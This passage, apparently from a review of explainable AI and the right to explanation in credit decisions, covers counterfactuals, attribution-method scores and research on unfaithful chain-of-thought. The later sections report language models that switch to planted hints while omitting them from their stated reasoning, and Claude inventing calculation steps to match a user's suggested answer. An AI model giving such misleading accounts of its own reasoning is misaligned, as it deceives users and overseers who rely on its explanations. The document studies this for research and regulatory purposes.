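Without such additions, they find it hard to imagine current methods being suitable for the AI Act's right to an explanation. Their theorems do not measure how much information a guarantee adds, so the theorems do not show how smooth a model must be for its explanations to be useful in practice.

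### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben, Meding and König, in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, agree that something is wrong when an explanation conflicts with common sense, but show that the decision itself may still be correct. For example, an explanation might indicate that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances. Lawyers and philosophers often suggest that people can use such conflicts to contest decisions.

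Researchers trained a deep decision tree on 1,000 German credit records and searched for the refused applicant whose application needed the smallest change to be approved. This applicant had asked for 1,344 and would have been approved for 1,382, which is 38 more. LIME likewise gave the requested amount a positive weight. Two almost identical applications should normally get the same answer, so at least one of these answers must be a mistake. But the mistake could be the approval at 1,382, in which case the applicant has found a flaw in the model and the refusal is still correct.

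In an example with numbers adapted from one of their proofs, a lender wants to approve people whose chance of repayment is above 50%, but its model estimates double the true chance for anyone below that level. An applicant with a true chance of 20% gets an estimate of 40% and is refused. A very similar person with a true chance of 26% gets an estimate of 52% and a loan. The first applicant can point to the second as proof of inconsistency, but the lender should have refused both.

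A LIME weight with the wrong sign proves even less. In another part of the same example, the model's estimate falls from 90% to 80% as the true chance rises from 55% to 60%. The direction is wrong, but both people correctly get the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues also show that a wrong sign proves an error in the model's estimates only if LIME's sum fits the model closely enough. Common sense can also be mistaken, since a lender may rightly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently.

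The credit example is extreme because the researchers chose the most striking case they could find. The deep tree was also right only 68% of the time, while approving everybody would have been right 70% of the time. Better models should produce fewer such absurd results, but with any model, an inconsistency between two decisions does not show which one is wrong.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

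Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that bear more directly on the decision itself.

The simplest case is an error in the data. If the refused applicant proves that the missed payment never happened, the corrected score is 30, and the applicant qualifies for the loan under the lender's own rule. The lender could still refuse only by disputing its own model.

Developers make many arbitrary choices when training a model, such as the random numbers that start the training. Different choices often produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose 70 of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 30 approve. If refusal is right, 30% of the models are wrong, and if approval is right, 70% are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person.

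The disagreement among the models is a good argument against relying on the procedure for this applicant, but it does not mean there is a 30% chance that the refusal was wrong. If refusal is the right answer, the 70 models that refused are all correct. The applicant can fairly object that the outcome depended on an arbitrary choice and ask for a person to review the case.

The remaining kind is relevant evidence that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating might produce dated drafts of the essay, and a loan applicant might show a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues support using such evidence with a theorem that taking more evidence into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. As stated, the theorem holds only when the lender's threshold for approval is a 50% chance of repayment. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance and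 has 100 applicants who all appear to have an 85% chance. It approves everyone and is wrong about 15. New evidence then divides the applicants into 50 with a 96% chance and 50 with a 74% chance. The lender approves the first group, 2 of whom default, and refuses the second, 37 of whom would have repaid, so it is now wrong about 39.

A lender that insists on an 80% chance of repayment in effect treats a default as four times as bad as turning away a good borrower. With that weighting, more evidence reduces the weighted total of the lender's mistakes from 60 to 45. The lender should therefore listen to the evidence, because it helps by the lender's own standards, though it does not necessarily help the average applicant.

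Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European data protection law may already entitle people to all this evidence, partly because the law lets them express their point of view. They concede that some of their proposals would be costly. No court has yet required a lender to train 100 models to answer a complaint.

### Finding the right counterfactual

Their analysis deliberately leaves out discrimination, where a counterfactual can be much stronger evidence, as in Górski's example of the 55-year-old borrower. But one decision can have several counterfactual explanations, and some may not reveal the discrimination. Huang and Grote imagine a rejected candidate, Kenji, who would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. An employer that could choose would give him the first explanation. Discrimination may also appear only when several characteristics are changed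 together. A model that rejects a black woman might still reject her if she were a white woman or a black man, but accept her if she were a white man. Checking every combination of five protected characteristics, with one alternative for each, takes 31 tests.

This is one reason Huang and Grote propose letting people test their own counterfactuals. They limit the number of tests because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. People would then need to choose their tests well, and many would not know what to ask. Huang and Grote therefore suggest case workers who know the law and the system and can identify useful questions, as a doctor does when a patient has a headache.

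Another of their examples shows how a counterfactual can work with outside evidence. A model predicts that a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual shows that the prediction depended on his diet. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is generally sensible. But this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron, so the pattern does not apply to him. The counterfactual alone would not have shown that the prediction was doubtful. It could help the patient identify which fact about himself to bring up, provided he or a case worker knew enough medicine to see the connection.

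### Scores for legal compliance

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity. They then weighted the ratings according to their reading of what each part of the AI Act requires. For the right to an explanation of an individual decision, SHAP came first with 0.80 out of 1, followed by anchors with 0.68. The same formula gives LIME only 0.40.

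The paper describes the scores as expert opinions, which do not prove that a method complies with the law. ChatGPT produced the first ratings, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature. They found that moderate changes to the legal weights did not change the ranking, but they did not report a similar check on the ratings, which matter just as much.

Sovrano and colleagues define stability as giving similar explanations for similar cases, and they read the Act as requiring it. They gave SHAP a 4 for stability because its attributions are usually stable "for a fixed model and input". That describes giving one applicant the same explanation twice, which is different from giving similar applicants similar explanations. LIME, anchors and the two methods based on minimal changes to the input all received a 1. If SHAP also received a 1, its total would drop to 0.67, just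 below that of anchors.

Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP full marks for identifying the features that influenced an output, provided the calculation is exact. This is compatible with the findings of Günther and colleagues, who start from exact attributions and show how little follows from them about other cases. The first paper gives a regulator some reassurance that a letter names the right features, but the second gives reason to worry about using the letter to check the model for discrimination.

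### Rudin's alternative and the replies

Rudin would avoid all these difficulties by using interpretable models for serious decisions, so nobody would have to choose between explanation methods that disagree. One reason to expect such models to be accurate enough is that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, and a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one.

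The German credit data offer modest support. Freiesleben and colleagues also trained a tree limited to three levels of questions, which was right 73% of the time, compared with 68% for the deep tree. But a deep tree grown without limits is a weak comparison because it tends to memorise its training data, and a well-built complex model might have been more accurate than both.

The older reply to Rudin is that accuracy sometimes requires complexity. Lundberg and Lee agreed that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, and offered SHAP for cases where a simple model is not good enough. Another reply is that people can miss a visible flaw in an interpretable model, as they did in the New York apartment study.

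Günther and colleagues' results partly support Rudin, since explanations describe simple models best. But by simple, Rudin means that people can follow the model, and a function can be smooth enough for its gradients to be informative while still involving far more arithmetic than anyone could follow. Günther and colleagues note that researchers have built accurate image classifiers whose outputs change only gradually. A developer might therefore be able to keep a complex model and guarantee how it behaves on inputs close to each case, although nobody has yet established how strong the guarantee would have to be.

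In a newer reply about language models, *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) shares Rudin's low opinion of explanations added afterwards, but argues that her advice assumed a choice that many organisations no longer have. An organisation that needs to read letters from benefit claimants can use a language model for this, but not a decision tree. This is a fair point about tasks that depend on unstructured text, but a lender whose data already consist of income, debt and missed payments can still choose a simple model.

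Leonelli proposes that a language model read the claimant's documents and fill in a fixed set of facts, such as employment, income, residency and past contributions. A Bayesian network, a diagram of how facts affect one another's probabilities, would then calculate whether the claimant qualifies. Experts would design the network in advance, and it would have the language model reread the documents if the extracted facts were inconsistent. The claimant could inspect the whole calculation and challenge any part of it.

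This is still a design, and Leonelli describes the step from ordinary language to fixed facts as unsolved. If the language model misread a payslip, the network would reason correctly from the wrong income, and the inconsistency check would catch the mistake only if it contradicted something else in the file. But the claimant would see the wrong figure and could use the payslip to correct it, without knowing why the language model had misread it.

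## When a language model explains its own advice

Leonelli would limit the language model to reading documents, but many people already use one as the whole advisory system. A loan officer can paste an application into a chatbot, ask whether to approve it, and then ask why. The chatbot will almost always reply in clear, confident prose. MYCIN had to look up the rules it had used to explain its advice, but a language model writes its reasons the same way it writes its advice, by repeatedly predicting the next word. This process does not require the reasons to match the calculation that produced the advice.

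### Reasons written before and after the answer

If the officer asks for reasons after the chatbot has recommended a refusal, those reasons cannot have influenced the recommendation. The model processes the conversation so far, including its own advice, and writes an explanation that fits it. This is much like a program commenting on a chess engine's move, except that the same network produced both the advice and the explanation.

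Many recent models, such as DeepSeek-R1, write a reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The model predicts each new word from the text so far, including the trace, so the trace can affect the answer. But the model also does many calculations to produce each word, and these don't appear in the trace. A trace may therefore omit something that decided the answer, or give reasons for an answer the model had in effect already reached.

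Users often don't see the trace either. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show a summary instead, which can leave out parts of the trace.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually don't know what caused a model's answer, so they test its explanations by supplying a cause themselves:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer, usually a wrong one.
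3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) describes a model that was asked which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a hint, the model correctly chose the Mississippian culture. When the researchers added that a Stanford professor with an IQ of 130 thought the answer was Hohokam, the model switched to that answer. In one response it wrote that Mississippian seemed to fit best but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another it did not mention the professor and gave only the false reason that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds. A reader of the second response would think the model had made a mistake about archaeology.

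The test is not perfect, because models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason. Chua and Evans found that models changed their answers 1% to 5% of the time without a hint and roughly 10% to 30% of the time with one, so in a few of the cases that researchers keep, the hint may not have caused the change.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced this kind of test. Hints such as an expert's supposed opinion changed models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned the hints. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the test to models that write long reasoning traces. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

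Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints written in words changed 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of these cases, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not clearly acknowledge hints more often.

The models' final answers matter more to users. By a rougher count based on keywords, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the information. They may instead be writing short answers, but either way, a user who reads only the answer will miss the hint.

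Hints can also be less explicit than in these tests. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models on 5,100 prompts containing clues to someone's preference. All 15 were less likely to acknowledge a preference when it came from a tool they had used, such as a search, than when it was in the user's message. They also acknowledged it less when they had to infer it. Two changes to the instructions did not reliably solve the problem. If this holds for lending, a chatbot would be less likely to mention a manager's dislike of risky borrowers if it learned of it from an email in the file than if the loan officer stated it outright.

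### Different tests, different figures

The results for DeepSeek-R1 show how much these percentages depend on the test:

| Test | Changed answers for which R1 acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| Yanda Chen and colleagues, six kinds of hint | 39% |
| Chua and Evans, a professor's opinion | 59% |
| Chua and Evans, a black square beside one option | 25% |
| Chua and Evans, the user asks "Are you sure?" | Near 0% |
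| Young, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% |
| Young, judged by keywords and a panel of three models | 94.8% |

Young's hints were more explicit than Yanda Chen's, which probably explains part of the difference between their results. But the last two rows come from the same responses, scored in two ways. The keyword method counted any mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on it. A trace that mentions the professor's opinion and then presents the same answer as an independent conclusion would pass the keyword test but could fail Claude's stricter one. Across all 12 models, the professor's opinion was the most acknowledged hint under the keyword method (97.3%) but the second least acknowledged under Claude's judgment (53.9%). In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young concludes that faithfulness is not an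 objective property of a model that a single number can express.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object that a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any account in ordinary sentences has to compress an enormous calculation. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures.

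A failed hint test does not make the whole trace a fabrication. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that such traces are often more than rationalisations after the fact. The hint may push the reasoning slightly towards one answer as it goes along, and the model may leave it out because mentioning it would not help to reach an answer. But the test is designed so that the hint is what changed the answer. Whether the trace is called incomplete or unfaithful, it omits the most important information for someone who wants to know what would have led to a different result.

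Traces are much more reliable when a model has to write out its reasoning to complete the task. In 21,272 runs with hints too complicated to use without writing out steps, METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* found at most three in which the trace neither showed the steps nor mentioned the hint. But many of the influences that worry borrowers and regulators, such as a postcode or a first name, are simple enough to affect a model without it writing anything down.

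Training may also favour explanations that leave things out. DeepSeek's ordinary model, which shares its starting point with R1, acknowledged the professor only 7% of the time. Developers trained R1 mainly on whether its final answers were right, but they often train ordinary chatbots with a second model that scores how much people would like the whole response. Chua and Evans had no access to these scoring models, so they used GPT-4o as a substitute. It consistently gave higher scores to responses that concealed the hint. In the temple-mound example, it gave the honest response 0 points and the misleading one 9. This evidence is indirect, but it fits the explanation that admitting to following a professor against one's own reasoning looks worse than arguing confidently for the same answer.

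### How Claude added 36 and 59

Hint tests only compare a model's inputs with its outputs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, while it answered simple questions. They built an approximate copy of the network from parts that often correspond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6, and traced how these parts influenced one another.

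When the model added 36 and 59, two calculations ran side by side. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum had to end in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. The last-digit part also became active in other texts where the model had to add. In one, the model was working out the year of a journal article. When the researchers replaced the part for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

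When asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used this method. They suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to add separately, as training adjusted its weights to produce correct answers.

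One sum cannot show how often such mismatches happen. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose successful cases to publish. But other models also have their own ways of adding. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, describes three mid-sized models that represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them by a method resembling the movement of a clock's hands.

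Claude explained its sum only after giving the answer, but in a harder problem it wrote out the steps first, and they were misleading too. It had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user had suggested that the result was 4. The model divided 4 by 5 internally and wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested result, the written steps changed to match. In an easier problem that required the square root of 64, the model wrote 8 whatever the user suggested, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes that reasoning as faithful. The two sets of steps look equally careful, so a reader could discover the invented step only by calculating the cosine.

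### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a paper on how badly people explain their own behaviour. In one of their studies, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices from common beliefs about what causes such choices, rather than by observing the actual cause. The researchers at Anthropic explain Claude's account of how it adds numbers in much the same way.

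The comparison supports the objection that it is unfair to demand more of a machine than of a person, but it does not make the chatbot's account more reliable. The stocking study is a reason to be careful with explanations from both people and chatbots.

A lender also has less excuse for relying on the chatbot's account than on a loan officer's. It can easily rerun the model on the same application with a different postcode, whereas a loan officer can't forget the original postcode and decide again. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses experiments of this kind to test explanations without planting hints, and found that some traces did not mention important parts of a model's decision. It also cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found leading models answering yes both when asked whether X was greater than Y and when asked whether Y was greater than X. A lender could likewise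 ask a chatbot whether applicant A is a greater risk than applicant B, and then whether B is a greater risk than A.

The lender also has more reason to run such checks on a model, because one officer's unconscious dislike of a neighbourhood affects only that officer's customers, while a model with the same bias could affect every application the lender receives.

### What users make of the reasons

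Users seldom run such checks, and the reasons themselves tend to increase their trust. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 Americans answered difficult factual questions with help from an imaginary chatbot called Theta. The researchers had asked ChatGPT why a particular answer was correct, even when it was wrong, so every explanation was written to support an answer chosen in advance. These are the shares of people who agreed with Theta:

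| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Without links, explanations raised agreement with wrong answers by less than five points, which could be due to chance. With links, the rise was almost nine points, so the effect is probably real.

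Theta's explanations also seemed equally good whether its answer was right or wrong. When there were no links, people rated the justification at 5.52 on a seven-point scale for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also reduced the share of people who said they would probably ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer, from 65% to 28%.

Length alone can have a similar effect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People were less confident when the explanation expressed doubt with the words "I am not sure".

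People may also misjudge which explanations tell them how a model works. Palod and colleagues asked the participants in their exam experiment whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 56.5% of the full reasoning traces and 83% of the one-sided arguments, even though a different model had written the arguments after seeing the answer. They probably rated the arguments higher only because they were easier to read.

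Participants accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found a trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they did not. They judged the answer correctly in 55.8% of cases when they found the trace helpful and 66.7% when they did not. However, participants rated each trace after deciding whether to believe the answer, and may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion. The results therefore don't establish that confusing traces are better for people.

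### Checking the argument

Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 misdescribed what the network did, but it was a good argument that the sum is 95. Anyone who doubts the answer can check it by following the steps. Like the highlighted path through a maze, such an argument is useful even if the model found the answer another way.

A bad argument can help people spot a wrong answer if they notice the argument's flaw. When asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta said yes, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this. People still agreed with 69.7% of those answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

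*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found a similar pattern when researchers put errors into a model's reasoning. People who spotted an error trusted the model much less, but those who missed it trusted the model almost as much as if the reasoning had been sound. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with its conclusion. Links can make checking easier, but 189 of the 308 people who used Theta never opened one.

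A loan officer can use a chatbot's reasons as a list of things to look up. If the reasons include a missed payment, the officer can check the file for it. If they include debts that are too high for the applicant's income, the officer can compare the two figures and decide whether that is a good reason to refuse. These checks do not show that the facts affected the recommendation, so the lender should also run the application again with those facts changed and see whether the recommendation changes. It should do this before sending the chatbot's reasons to the applicant as an explanation of the refusal.
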